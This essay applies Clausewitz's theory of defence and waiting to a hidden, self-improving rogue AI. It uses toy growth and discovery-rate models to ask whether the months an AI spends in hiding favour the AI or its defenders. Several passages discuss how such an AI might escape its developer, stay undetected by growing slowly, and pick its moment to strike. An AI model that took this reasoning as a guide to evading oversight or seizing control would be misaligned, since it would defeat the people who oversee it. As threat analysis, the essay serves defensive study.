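# Clausewitz's benefit of waiting, and whether time favours defenders against a self-improving rogue AI

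## The question: does waiting help those who defend against a rogue AI?

In *On War*, the nineteenth-century military theorist Clausewitz argued that any time an attacker leaves unused helps the defender, an idea known as the benefit of waiting. People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence face a similar question. Suppose an AI system begins to pursue its own aims, against the wishes of the people who built it, and stays hidden for months. Do those months help the AI or the people who would have to stop it? Steady work on security and monitoring may be enough if the time helps the defenders, but if it helps the AI, a delayed search may come too late to stop it.

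### Clausewitz and his idea of defence

Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) joined the Prussian army as a boy and spent much of his career fighting the French. They captured him in the war of 1806, and he joined the Russian army in 1812, the year Napoleon invaded Russia. From 1818 he directed the war academy in Berlin, which left him time to write. When he died, the manuscript of *On War* was in sealed packets, and his widow Marie published it in 1832.

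Clausewitz left *On War* unfinished. In a late note he called only the first chapter of Book One complete, and he described Book Six, on defence, as a mere essay that he would have rewritten along different lines. The benefit of waiting comes from Book Six, so it would be a mistake to treat it as proven. But in the same note he stood by his ruling principles and counted the greater strength of defence among the propositions he found evident.

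Clausewitz defines defence as warding off a blow, and its distinguishing feature is waiting for that blow. Its object is to preserve, which is a negative aim because the defender wants only to keep the attacker from getting something he does not have. The attacker's aim of getting it is positive. A defender can also hit back, and Clausewitz describes defence as a shield made of well-aimed blows. So a government that hunts down a rogue AI after it has begun to seize computers is still defending, because it wants to keep control where it was.

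Clausewitz's benefit of waiting is that "time which is allowed to pass unused accumulates to the credit of the defender", in a modern translation of *On War*. His reasoning is that keeping is easier than taking, and that things stay as they are when nobody acts. The defender benefits whether the attacker holds off from fear, laziness or bad judgement, but the benefit depends heavily on the time being unused.

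### Rogue AI, self-improvement and relative strength

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not authorise and acts to stop people from retraining it, restricting it or switching it off. A model that makes mistakes is not rogue in this sense, and neither is one that carries out a criminal's orders, because the aims are the user's.

It matters where a rogue AI runs. An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run it. A rogue AI inside a developer's computers uses machines that the developer owns, monitors and can turn off. It doesn't have to pay for hardware and may have access to some of the best in the world, but it runs where people are most able to stop it. A rogue AI outside has copied its weights to machines the developer doesn't control. It has to find its own hardware and money,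 but no one can turn off all its copies at once. This distinction depends only on where the weights run. Thousands of firms can use a model over the internet without its weights ever leaving its developer's data centres.

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers the most extreme version of the outside case, in which an AI has spread across the globe and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He examines three responses: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics over a wide area, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI built for use against the rogue system. The first two would damage much of what the defenders want to preserve, which suggests that the problem becomes much harder once the AI is out.

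Self-improvement means that an AI system does research or engineering that makes it or its successors more capable. The term covers both modest steps, such as writing better tools for the same model, and training a new model from scratch.

Relative strength is the defender's strength divided by the attacker's, and waiting helps the defender only while this ratio rises. If the defender's strength doubles while the attacker's triples, the defender is relatively weaker than before. Strength here means everything that helps one side take or keep control (computers, money, skill, access, human helpers). Combining all of these into one number is a simplification, but it makes both sides of the argument discuss the same thing.

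### Who the defenders are

The defenders include governments, AI developers, companies whose servers or bank accounts a rogue AI might want to use, and the AI systems that work for any of these. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen the security around model weights and the techniques used to make them, and that both governments and developers improve how they govern safety.

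How much such a defensive AI could do depends on whom it works for. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses five possible employers: a private security company, the police, the army, the security services, and the state's leadership. A security company has few legal options outside its clients' servers. The police can act only after someone breaks a law, and only in their own state's territory. An army or a secret service can reach further, but risks escalation with other countries. If the owner of the dangerous system sees no danger in it, outsiders may have no right to interfere with it until it commits a crime.

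### Two opposite expectations

The case that time favours the defenders can start from numbers. The rogue AI is a lone system, or several copies of it, that has to stay hidden, while developers, governments and companies have far more computers and AI of their own. While the rogue AI sits idle, they patch software, watch networks and build better defences. They would do much of this anyway to protect against ordinary criminals, so Clausewitz's remark that the defender "reaps where he has not sowed" fits rather well. Defenders also have the law on their side. otto.barten and Martin mention money, manpower, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities as things a defensive AI might have and an offensive one might lack. The hidden AI also runs some risk every month of being discovered, and a single discovery could be enough to end it.

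The pessimist can accept Clausewitz's sentence but deny that it applies here, because it is about time the attacker does not use. A rogue AI may use every hour by copying itself to more machines, gathering money and computers, and improving itself. From outside, an AI that is preparing could look the same as one that is doing nothing. A rogue AI also has freedoms that the defenders lack. As otto.barten and Martin describe it, the AI can spread to any server it can break into, manipulate people, and hire helpers with stolen money. It needs to find only one of the many weak points the defenders must guard. Most of what the defenders do in the meantime serves other purposes, and some of it could even help the AI, which can read published research.

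Neither of these points settles whether waiting helps the defenders. Both sides would use the time to strengthen their positions, so who gains ground depends on how fast each does so, and general considerations can't establish that. In the end, otto.barten and Martin are unsure whether attack or defence has the upper hand, and they admit that thinking about such scenarios rests on extrapolation, analogy and thought experiments. Their essay is good evidence of what each side could try, but it gives very little indication of how fast any of it would go.

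### Who is attacking whom?

The pages above treat the AI as the attacker, which needs some justification. A rogue AI that wants control over computers, money or people has an attacker's aim, because it wants what it does not have. But it looks more like a defender in how it acts, because it keeps still and waits, and Clausewitz made waiting the mark of defence.

In the one chapter he considered finished, Clausewitz asks why fighting ever pauses, and he finds a single motive: one side expects a better moment later. It seems that only one side can have this motive at any given time, because a better moment for one is a worse moment for the other. If a state that has just lost a province will be in better shape in four weeks, it has good reason to put off fighting, and its enemy has good reason to fight before then. Similarly, a hidden AI and its opponents cannot both gain strength relative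 to each other by waiting. Both may still wait if one of them has misread the situation or is too weak to do anything else. Clausewitz says that his reasoning assumes full insight into the state of both sides.

A further complication is that a rogue AI may partly want to keep what it has: its existence, its present aims and the servers it has already taken. In that part of the contest, the developers want a change, since they want to retrain or delete the system. This fits Clausewitz's view that every attack which does not lead directly to peace ends in defence.

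It seems best to define attacker and defender by each side's overall aim, regardless of who is waiting at the moment. The attacker is the side that wants to change who holds what. A rogue AI that seeks control therefore remains the attacker during a year of hiding, and the developers remain the defenders while they hunt for it. This definition also leaves open whether waiting helps the defender. If "defender" just meant the side that benefits from delay, waiting would help the defender by definition.

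The more serious difficulty is that defenders may not know there is a threat. They can await a blow only if they expect one, and a developer who believes that its model behaves well does not. Clausewitz noticed that a conqueror decides on war sooner than the "unconscious defender" and may catch him unprepared, but he set the matter aside as foreign to war proper, with the advice that the weaker side should always be armed. He adds that a conqueror is a lover of peace, who would much prefer to march in unopposed, and that war begins only when somebody resists. A rogue AI that spreads quietly from server to server would be this kind of conqueror. In Clausewitz's sense there would not yet be a war, because the servers' owners would not have noticed the AI taking possession and so would not be resisting it.

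In Clausewitz's account of battle, the defender also has the advantage of concealment. He stays out of sight almost until the decisive moment, while the attacker has to approach along roads where others can observe him. With a rogue AI, the attacker is the one who stays out of sight. Even an open attack might leave defenders unsure who was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played a committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. Because the scenario was invented, the exercise can show what officials would want to know but not how long they would take to find out.

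Defenders who do not know that they face a rogue AI can still benefit from waiting, because a patch that keeps out criminals may keep out an AI too. But they benefit less, because they cannot direct their work against an opponent they do not know about, and so may leave some of the time unused.

### What the answer depends on

Whether waiting helps the defenders depends partly on how fast the rogue AI's strength grows while it hides, through gathering resources and self-improvement, and how fast the defenders' strength grows over the same months. It also depends on the gap at the start. An AI with a millionth of its opponents' strength would have to outgrow them for a long time before anyone noticed the difference, but one that starts with access to a leading developer's hardware may begin much closer. It is also unclear how close the AI has to get. otto.barten and Martin argue that victory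 in a single domain could be enough for a takeover, for instance if the AI got hold of a weapon of mass destruction and used it for blackmail. In that case it would never have to match the defenders overall.

The discovery rate, *h*, is the chance per month that someone finds the hidden AI and stops it. A high *h* can outweigh even very fast growth, because discovery ends the growth. *h* probably rises as the AI grows, since an AI that takes over more machines and moves more money gives people more to notice.

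The remaining factor is when each side chooses to act. otto.barten and Martin describe one AI that settles into the economy, secretly builds up resources and strikes once it is strong enough, and another that strikes early from inside the laboratory, at poor odds, because it expects its developers to shut it down. In the second case, there is hardly any time for either side to benefit from waiting. The defenders can also choose when to act, but only once they learn that there is something to act against.

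## Why Clausewitz thought time helps the defender, and when he thought it does not

Clausewitz wrote about time in at least five of the eight books of *On War*, some of which were much closer to finished than others. His sentence about unused time comes from Book Six, which he never revised, and he left Books Seven and Eight, which contain most of the exceptions, as sketches. In the finished opening chapter of Book One, he says that an expected change will favour one side, but he doesn't say that it will be the defender. The exceptions are therefore about as likely as the rule to reflect his considered view.

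### Keeping is easier than taking

Clausewitz makes the basic argument, that keeping is easier than taking, in the first chapter of Book Six, *Offence and Defence*. Assuming both sides have equal means, he compares their contest to a lawsuit and cites the Latin proverb *beati sunt possidentes*, "happy are those in possession". If two people claim a house and one lives in it, she can stay there as long as the other doesn't go to court.

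The comparison also helps show a limit of the argument that time favours the defender. If a claimant spends a year collecting evidence, the occupant may be worse off at the end of it. Clausewitz had in mind pauses that come from fear, laziness or error, not pauses to prepare.

The defender's other advantage in this chapter is the use of ground, and Clausewitz concludes that defence is in itself the stronger form of war. In a later essay on the culminating point of victory, which editors print at the end of Book Seven, he traces this strength to four sources: the ground, a theatre of war prepared in advance, the support of the people, and waiting. Waiting helps because the side that ought to move often lacks the resolution to act, and whole campaigns pass without a result. The benefit therefore depends on the attacker's character and on how much he has at stake. In the Seven Years' War (1756–63),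 the Austrian commander Daun left Frederick the Great of Prussia in peace in Silesia and Saxony. Clausewitz thinks Daun would never have done so in Bohemia, which was Austria's own land.

Even in Book Six, chapter 1, Clausewitz treats waiting as temporary. He says that because defence has a negative aim, a side should use it only while weakness compels it to, and should abandon it once it is strong enough to pursue a positive aim. He calls it absurd to fight a war in which victories serve only to ward off blows. The defender waits in order to be stronger when he strikes back, so he needs some reason to believe he will be.

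### Why an attack weakens as it advances

The argument from possession concerns an attacker who does nothing. Clausewitz had a separate reason to think that time also works against an attacker who moves, which is that advancing uses up his strength. In Book Seven, chapter 4, Clausewitz lists seven causes:

1. The attacker has to occupy the country he came to take.
2. He has to guard the country behind him, so that supplies can reach him.
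3. He loses men in battle and to sickness.
4. His depots of supplies and reinforcements are further and further away.
5. He has to besiege or blockade fortresses.
6. His side relaxes its efforts.
7. His allies leave him.

Fortresses are one example of this. According to the essay on the culminating point, an attacker who passes a fortress near his supply line must leave behind a force at least twice the size of its garrison. Often half the garrison is people who had taken no part in the war before, so the defender ties up good troops while giving up very little. Clausewitz compares a conquering army to a lamp whose flame shrinks as the oil sinks away from it.

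He admits that other causes may offset these seven. The defender may be weakening too, so the net result depends on all the quantities together. In the essay he sets out what an advancing attacker stands to gain. The defeated army usually loses more men than the victor, and it also loses stores and bridges. The defender loses provinces that would have supplied recruits, and the attacker can live off that land. The defender's administration may break down, his allies may change sides, and his people may lose heart. Defeat may instead make them fight harder, and Clausewitz says a general can only guess which will happen.

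Still, Clausewitz believes that the attacker's superiority shrinks in most cases. One reason is that the attacker must immediately detach troops to hold a conquered province, which adds to his strength only slowly and indirectly. Another is that he can get some things, above all men, only from home. Clausewitz's conclusion depends on these reasons, and they don't always apply. When Frederick took Saxony in the Seven Years' War, the conquest made his army stronger, because Saxony fitted well with the lands he already held and shielded part of them.

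This list may apply only partly to a rogue AI. Several of the causes arise because a soldier guarding a bridge can't march on with the army. An AI that takes over a server needs no separate garrison, because the copy running there can hold the machine and do useful work at the same time. It also doesn't get sick, and distance hinders it little. In these respects a captured server is more like Saxony than the road to Moscow. The causes that depend on how other people react apply better. An AI that takes more will alarm more people, and human helpers may desert it as allies desert a conqueror. But people can react only to what they notice, so a hidden AI could avoid these reactions for a while.

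In Book Seven, chapter 5, Clausewitz argues that an attacker begins with superior force but uses up some of it every day to take territory that he hopes to keep or trade when peace comes. Clausewitz thinks that few attacks lead directly to peace. Most reach a point at which the remaining force is just enough to hold on and wait, which he calls the culminating point of the attack. If the attacker goes beyond it, the defender's reaction is usually much more violent than the original blow.

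Clausewitz argues that an attacker who goes too far is in danger even if he then stops and defends. Defence is the stronger form, but an exhausted attacker makes a poor defender. He is deep in foreign country, in a position he has not prepared, among hostile people, and he has provoked an enemy who might otherwise have stayed idle. Of the four sources of defensive strength, only the use of ground remains intact. He may also fail to notice when he passes the point beyond which he has gone too far. Clausewitz likens him to a horse pulling a load uphill, which finds it easier to keep going than to stop.

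An attacker who is growing weaker can still win. Clausewitz says in the essay that superior force is a means, and that it would be a mistake not to use the last of it if the enemy will fall before it runs out. Suppose an attacker starts with three times the defender's strength, loses ground on the way, and reaches the decisive battle with only one and a half times as much. Time has helped the defender, but he may still lose. The defenders against a rogue AI would have the same problem if their relative strength started very low and rose every month.

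### Four ways to wait

In Book Six, chapter 8, Clausewitz says a defender can choose how long to wait before fighting. He distinguishes four stages of defence, each with more waiting than the one before. In the first, the defender attacks as soon as the enemy enters the theatre of war. In the second, he takes up a position near the frontier and attacks when the enemy appears in front of it. In the third, he waits in that position for the enemy to assault it, as Frederick did in his camp at Bunzelwitz. In the fourth, he retreats into the interior of his country and lets the enemy follow.

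The longer the defender waits, the more he gains. An enemy who has to attack a prepared position may lose his nerve at the last moment, and one who has to march across a country leaves part of his army behind on the way. But the defender also loses more by waiting, because the enemy occupies more land for longer and deprives him of what that land would have given him. Clausewitz describes this as borrowing, because the defender strengthens himself now by giving up some of what he would have later. He thinks the damage to the army is mostly indirect and late, so waiting can still be worthwhile.

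Clausewitz counts the lack of a decision as a success in itself for the defender, as long as he still holds the frontier. The attacker came to take the theatre of war, and he has not done so if he hasn't dared to enter it, or has looked at the defender's position and declined to fight. The defender has kept everything without beating him, and the attacker has lost time.

After a retreat into the interior, this no longer holds. The attacker may now occupy all the territory he wanted, and he keeps it if nothing further happens. Clausewitz says that the land is "only lent to him", but the defender must eventually act to get it back. The defender has more time than one whose fortresses are under siege, because he can wait until the enemy is at his weakest. Clausewitz says that delay is in the defender's interest for as long as he gains strength and the attacker grows weaker by the day. Once this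 advantage reaches its culminating point, as Clausewitz thinks it must, the defender has to bring on the decision. Clausewitz gives no general date for this, since it depends on too many circumstances, though winter is the usual turning point. If the defender can't prevent the enemy from wintering in the land he has seized, he should normally regard it as lost.

The rule is stricter than necessary, since the defender's relative strength can also rise while both sides grow or both decline. Clausewitz described the clearest case, in which the defender grows stronger while the attacker weakens.

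The difference between holding the frontier and retreating matters a good deal in defending against a rogue AI. An AI that still runs inside its developer's computers and has not taken control of anything is like an enemy who has not crossed the border. The developer loses nothing while the AI waits. Once an AI has copied itself to other people's machines, it has crossed the border. Its opponents cannot count the absence of a fight as a success, because the AI holds those machines until someone takes them back, and it may be using them. On Clausewitz's account, these defenders can wait for a better moment, but not indefinitely.

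### Torres Vedras and Moscow

Clausewitz's two best examples of waiting come from the wars against Napoleon. In the autumn of 1810 the British commander Wellington withdrew into fortified lines at Torres Vedras, which protected Lisbon, and the French marshal Masséna followed him. Wellington waited inside the lines until hunger and bad weather had weakened the French so much that they began to retreat of their own accord. Clausewitz says the defenders' weapons played no part in weakening them. He also cites the case as an exception to his rule about winter, because Masséna stayed for a long time and still retreated.

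Wellington could wait because he had a port behind him, where food could arrive for as long as he wanted to stay, and no enemy could get at his rear. The British supported him from the sea, and the French had used up much of their strength across the wide territory of Spain. A strong position without these conditions can be a trap. In 1756 the Saxon army shut itself up in a fortified camp at Pirna with limited supplies, hoping for relief, and 17,000 men eventually surrendered there. Clausewitz doesn't consider even this a complete failure, because the camp kept Frederick from invading Bohemia that year, when the Austrians were so unprepared that they would probably have lost it. The delay did help the defending side, though the benefit went to the Austrians rather than the Saxons who surrendered.

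Clausewitz thought the plainest case of an attacker ruined by his own efforts was Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812. The Russians retreated hundreds of miles, as far as Moscow, and the French followed. Clausewitz writes that only about 90,000 of the 300,000 men in the French centre reached the city. The French had detached no more than 13,000, which leaves a loss of 197,000. Although the campaign had plenty of bloody fighting, he attributes less than a third of that loss to battles, so more than 130,000 men must have been lost in other ways.

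Clausewitz doesn't recommend retreat to everyone. In Book Eight, chapter 8, he explains that the Russians had reason to expect large reinforcements, that much of Europe was secretly hostile to Napoleon, that an exhausting war in Spain was tying him down, and that Russia had the space for a very long retreat. Their success required sacrifices that he believes most countries could not have made. He also says they hit upon the best possible plan on the spur of the moment. In Book Three, chapter 17, he lists among the lessons of 1812 that nobody can conquer a very large empire, though he thinks people might easily have known this beforehand.

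Clausewitz argues in Book Six, chapter 8 that hunger does not win a war by itself, though both cases can give that impression. An invading army goes hungry because the defending army prevents it from spreading out to find food. Without that opposition, it could soon feed itself. The threat of battle must therefore be present throughout, even when nobody fights, and waiting works only for a defender who is able to act. Similarly, a rogue AI that is short of computers will stay short only if someone actively stops it from getting more.

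Clausewitz also warns that military history makes waiting look better than it is. Many attackers gave up without a battle, and historians credited the mountains, the rivers or the clever positions of the defence. He thinks the usual cause was the attacker's weak will. Generals who were afraid to fight, or whose governments had little interest in the war, invented respectable reasons for their inaction, and those reasons entered the historical record. In Book Three, chapter 16, he estimates that armies in the older wars over minor interests spent nine-tenths of their time inactive. Clausewitz concluded from the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon that this inactivity was not inevitable. He says it would have been folly to face Napoleon with the defences the Prussians had dared to use against Daun.

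Clausewitz's evidence probably applies least well to a rogue AI on this point. Much of the unused time in his histories came from timid generals and half-hearted governments, and we have no reason to assume that an AI would share their failings.

### When the defender weakens faster

In Book Eight, chapter 8, Clausewitz rejects the idea that a defender can, as a general plan, win just by outlasting his opponent. The defender is usually the weaker side, so equal losses hurt him more. If an attacker with 100,000 men and a defender with 50,000 each lose 20,000, the defender drops from half the attacker's strength to three-eighths of it. He has often lost territory and its resources as well. And if he only parries, one of the attacker's blows may eventually succeed.

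A defender too weak to strike back therefore has to hope for a change from outside, which Clausewitz says can only be political. Either the defender finds new allies or the attacker loses some. Frederick was in this position in the later part of the Seven Years' War. After his attacks on Bohemia and Moravia failed, he avoided battles, because even a victory weakened him too much, and he waited impatiently for each winter. Clausewitz defends Frederick against the charge that he had lost his spirit, because he kept what he had.

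In Book Eight, chapter 4, Clausewitz argues that both sides in a war need time, but the losing side can usually expect more from it, because other states grow envious or afraid of the winner and his coalition starts to break up. Clausewitz therefore advises the attacker to finish as quickly as he can, remarking that nobody crosses a wide ditch by jumping half of it first. If the attacker stops to wait for reinforcements, his enemy gets reinforcements too.

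The same chapter contains an exception in the attacker's favour. If the conquered provinces are essential to the rest of the country, losing them may gradually weaken what remains, and the conqueror may gain more than he loses without doing anything further. Clausewitz limits this to cases where the defender can no longer hit back and no help is coming, so that the war is really over. Still, the exception shows that which territory the attacker holds can matter more than how much. A rogue AI might reach that position sooner by controlling a few systems on which everyone else depends than by controlling many ordinary servers.

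### When the side favoured by the present should attack

In Book One, chapter 1, Clausewitz asks why armies ever stand still. One side may wait because it hopes for a better moment, but that doesn't explain why its enemy lets it wait. An even balance of forces can't explain a pause either, because the side with the positive aim would still have to move. By this reasoning one side should always be attacking, yet armies are inactive most of the time.

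His solution is that wanting a decision now is different from wanting to attack now. If A would rather fight in four weeks, then B would rather that A attacked today. But that doesn't mean B should attack today, because B would then lose the advantage of the defensive form. Clausewitz says B has to weigh that advantage against how much it would lose by waiting. If it would lose less by waiting, B does better to wait and fight on the defensive, even from a worse position.

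In Book Three, chapter 16, Clausewitz adds a small piece of arithmetic. A side that goes over to the attack gives up the extra strength of defence, and its enemy gains it. He compares this to the difference between *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, which is 2*b*. If *b* is the extra strength that defence gives, and *L* is what the side favoured by the present would lose by waiting, it should attack only if

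*L* > 2*b*.

Suppose A has a strength of 10, B has a strength of 11, and defending adds 2. If B attacks, it has 11 against 12. If A attacks, it has 10 against 13. So neither attacks, although B is stronger. Now suppose B expects to fall to 9 within a year while A stays the same. If B waits and A then attacks, B has 11 against 10, which is better than attacking today. Compared with defending today, B loses 2 points by waiting but would lose 4 by attacking, because it would give up the defender's bonus and A would gain it. If B expects to fall to 6, it would have only 8 against 10 next year, so attacking now at 11 against 12 is less bad.

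A quiet period is therefore weak evidence of whom time favours. In the first version of the example, B stays still even though it is losing ground. The result also depends on the size of *b*. Clausewitz believed it was very large, but he wrote before long-range weapons, as a note in the English text points out. We have no reason to expect *b* to be the same in a contest over computers as it was between armies with muskets. If it is small, even a modest loss from waiting would justify an attack.

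His second explanation for inaction is imperfect knowledge. A commander knows his own position but has only uncertain reports about the enemy's, so he may think it is the enemy's turn to move when it is his. Clausewitz concedes that this could cause rash attacks as easily as needless delay, but he thinks it causes more delay overall because people tend to overestimate their opponents. Developers who don't suspect that a hidden AI exists would make the opposite error, because they would assume they had no opponent.

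### A state whose position worsens every year

Clausewitz states the condition on waiting most explicitly in Book Eight, chapter 5. He says that a side should wait for better times only if it has reason to expect them, and that defensive war always rests on that prospect. If the enemy can expect more from the future, the side should attack. If neither can expect anything from it, the side with the positive aim has to act, because it alone loses from needless delay. The rule about unused time fits this last case best, because the attacker's delay is the only thing that changes.

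He then imagines a small state in conflict with a much stronger one. The small state foresees that its position will get worse each year. Clausewitz says that if war is unavoidable, it should attack while its situation is least bad. He doesn't think attacking gives it any advantage, and he expects the attack to make the disparity of forces greater. But the state must either settle the matter before the worst time arrives or win something in the meantime that it can use later.

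This seems to contradict his advice in Book One, where a side with poor prospects may do better to wait and defend. The right choice depends on how long it would have to wait. If the small state is certain that the enemy is about to advance, Clausewitz says it can stay on the defensive, because it then loses no time. If the enemy is in no hurry, the state's losses add up each year while the advantage of defence stays the same. With *b* at 2 and a loss of 1 point a year, the state should wait if it expects an attack in three years, but strike first if it expects one in five. Modern theorists of preventive war have developed this reasoning much further.

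Either side could be in the small state's position. A rogue AI would be in that position if it expected its developers to shut it down soon. Developers who know that an AI is loose and growing also have a motive to act now, and they can't count on it to attack while their defences are still stronger. By Clausewitz's reasoning in Book One, they should strike first only if waiting would harm them more than giving up the advantage of the defensive form. Otherwise, they should accept the worse prospects and prepare to be attacked.

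## How differences in growth decide whom time favours

Clausewitz's small state loses a fixed amount of strength each year, so simple subtraction shows when it should stop waiting. Money, computers and software tend to grow by percentages instead, so a party that has more also adds more. A large head start can last for decades or disappear within a few years, depending on fairly small differences in growth. The numbers in the examples below are made up to show how the quantities depend on each other, not to forecast how fast any real system would grow.

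### Steady growth

Suppose the defenders start K times as strong as a rogue AI, the attacker. Their strength doubles every T_D months and the attacker's doubles every T_A months. After t months the defenders have doubled t/T_D times and the attacker has doubled t/T_A times, so the defenders' relative strength is

K × 2^(t/T_D − t/T_A).

The attacker catches up when this falls to 1, which happens after

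t = log₂(K) / (1/T_A − 1/T_D)

months. Here log₂(K) is the number of doublings that lead from 1 to K. If the attacker grows no faster than the defenders, it never catches up.

Let K be 1,000, which is about ten doublings. If the attacker doubles every two months and the defenders every four, the attacker gains one doubling on them every four months and catches up after about 40 months. If the attacker takes three months to double, it gains only one doubling a year and catches up after about 120 months. Adding one month to the attacker's doubling time gives the defenders more than six extra years.

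Time favours the side with the shorter doubling time, however small that side is today. If the defenders start a million times stronger instead of a thousand times, the first attacker still catches up after 80 months.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, contains a similar calculation. In its example, an AI company owns $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and data centres, and has nine months to overtake the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. The company would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings multiply it by 512. The essay estimates that soon after AI reaches human level, physical capital would take about a year to double, though a later note describes faster growth as more plausible. At one doubling a year, the company would need almost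 nine years, even if everyone else's capital did not grow.

The formula's main weakness is that it assumes constant doubling times. In the 40-month example, the attacker has to double 20 times in a row, which multiplies its strength by a million. An AI that started with the equivalent of 100 advanced chips would finish with the equivalent of 100 million. Better software could supply part of that growth, but so large an increase would be hard for a system in hiding to achieve. A small party can often double quickly because it needs only a tiny share of the available resources. So fast early growth is weak evidence that an AI could keep that pace until it matched its opponents.

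### The chance of staying hidden

The attacker also has to avoid discovery for the whole time. If the discovery rate *h* is constant, the chance that nobody has found the AI after t months is

e^(−h·t).

With *h* at 0.05 a month, the AI lasts 20 months on average and has about a 14% chance of surviving 40 months. The table combines this rate with the catch-up formula when K is 1,000.

| Attacker doubles every | Defenders double every | Attacker catches up after | Chance of staying hidden that long |
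|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 40 months | 14% |
| 2 months | 3 months | 60 months | 5% |
| 3 months | 4 months | 120 months | 0.25% |
| 4 months | 4 months | never | – |

The formula multiplies the discovery rate *h* by the time t that the AI needs to catch up, so doubling either one reduces the AI's chances by the same amount. Defenders who can't grow faster can search harder instead. But if *h* were only 0.01, the attacker in the first row would have a 67% chance of staying hidden until it caught up.

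A 14% chance is also less reassuring if there is more than one rogue AI. If ten are hiding and each has that chance of lasting 40 months, the chance that at least one does is about 77%. This assumes that the discoveries are independent, which is probably too pessimistic, because finding one rogue AI would prompt people to look for others.

In practice the AI has some control over *h*. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) points out that attackers on computer networks often move slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alerts. Whether that would help a rogue AI depends on how fast the defenders are growing. If they double every four months, an AI that slows from a two-month to a three-month doubling time triples the period it has to survive, so slowing down helps only if it cuts *h* by more than two-thirds. If the defenders don't grow at all, the same change lengthens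 the period from 20 months to 30, so cutting *h* by a little over a third is enough. The faster the defenders grow, the more the AI has to cut *h* for slowing down to help, even if the defenders don't know that it exists.

Defenders can also slow an attacker directly. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* mentions human approval for risky actions, limits on data transfers and account lock-outs. In its model, a small improvement in detection speed relative to attack speed can offset an exponential increase in the number of attacks.

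Defenders may do better to spend more on stopping the AI once they find it than on searching for it. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares a defender who can improve only discovery with one who can also improve the response. When attacks are very cheap, the second defender does best in the model by putting all the extra spending into the response. This reduces the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 in the model's units, and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10.

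### When growth accelerates

With steady growth, a party's growth rate doesn't depend on its size. Self-improvement could change that, because a more capable AI may also be better at improving itself. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe this with a short equation. With a constant k added, it is

dA/dt = k·A^(1+s),

where A is the party's strength, k is how productive it is, and s is how much easier or harder growth becomes as A rises. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, k·A^s. If s is zero, the growth rate is constant and the party doubles at regular intervals, as before. If s is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last.

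To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^(1+s) and integrate. The result is

A = A₀ / (1 − s·k·A₀^s·t)^(1/s),

where A₀ is the party's strength at the start. The bracket shrinks to zero, and A becomes infinite, at time

t = 1/(s·k·A₀^s).

No real party becomes infinitely strong, because it runs out of something first. The date is better read as the point by which growth has become too fast for the equation to describe. Aghion and colleagues distinguish this kind of explosion from a milder one, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every moment.

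A party that starts smaller runs away later. Suppose s is 0.5 and the rogue AI starts at a thousandth of the defenders' size, with the same k. It then takes √1,000, or about 32, times as long to run away. If the defenders start at a growth rate that, held constant, would double their strength in four months, they run away after about a year. The rogue AI takes about 30 years, including almost nine for its first doubling.

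If both sides grow by the same equation, accelerating growth favours whichever is larger at the start. That is probably the defenders, even though people usually treat accelerating growth as the reason to fear a self-improving AI. Forethought makes this argument about countries, with s equal to 1. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, that ratio stays the same, but if each country's growth rate rises with its own output, the ratio keeps growing.

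How much protection this gives depends on s. With s at 0.1, the party that starts at a thousandth of the size takes only twice as long to run away, so it could make up the difference by being twice as productive. With s at 0.5, it would have to be 32 times as productive.

If s is below zero, growth slows as a party gets larger. Aghion and colleagues think this may describe much of innovation today, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. They compare research to fishing, where AI could provide better fishermen but wouldn't change what is in the pond. Slowing growth makes a sudden explosion less likely, but it also shrinks the leader's advantage. With s at −0.5 and the same k on both sides, a defenders' lead of 1,000 to 1 falls to less than 4 to 1 by the time the defenders have quadrupled in strength. The attacker never quite catches up, but it may not need to match the defenders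 to succeed.

### How a smaller party could keep up

Accelerating growth protects the larger side only if the smaller side can't copy its advances. Forethought considers copying the most convincing objection to its argument about countries, because it is often easy to imitate a discovery that was hard to make. Its essay gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The graph of performance against computing time in OpenAI's announcement was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. A rogue AI could also learn from such announcements.

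Copying may become harder once AI systems do most of the research. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks and spying to fall sharply at that point, because no humans would know the secrets. That would hinder a rogue AI outside the developer's computers, but one inside them might be among the researchers and so wouldn't have to steal the secrets.

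A rogue AI that copied all of the defenders' software would still need hardware to run it on. Similarly, Aghion and colleagues suggest that even if machines could imitate new technology almost immediately, poorer countries might still fall behind because they couldn't borrow enough to buy the machines.

The defenders count as one large party only if they share their advances. Forethought argues that the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded with each other, because they would grow as a bloc with the remaining three-quarters. By the same reasoning, a thousand companies that kept their security research to themselves might together be a thousand times as strong as the AI, but each would grow only as fast as its own size allowed. The AI could also benefit from trade by renting servers and buying software.

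Developers may also slow down for safety while a hidden AI keeps growing, which would give up some of their advantage. In the example with s at 0.5, a pause of a few months would hardly matter, because the AI needs 30 years. It could matter a lot if the AI started at half the defenders' strength instead of a thousandth.

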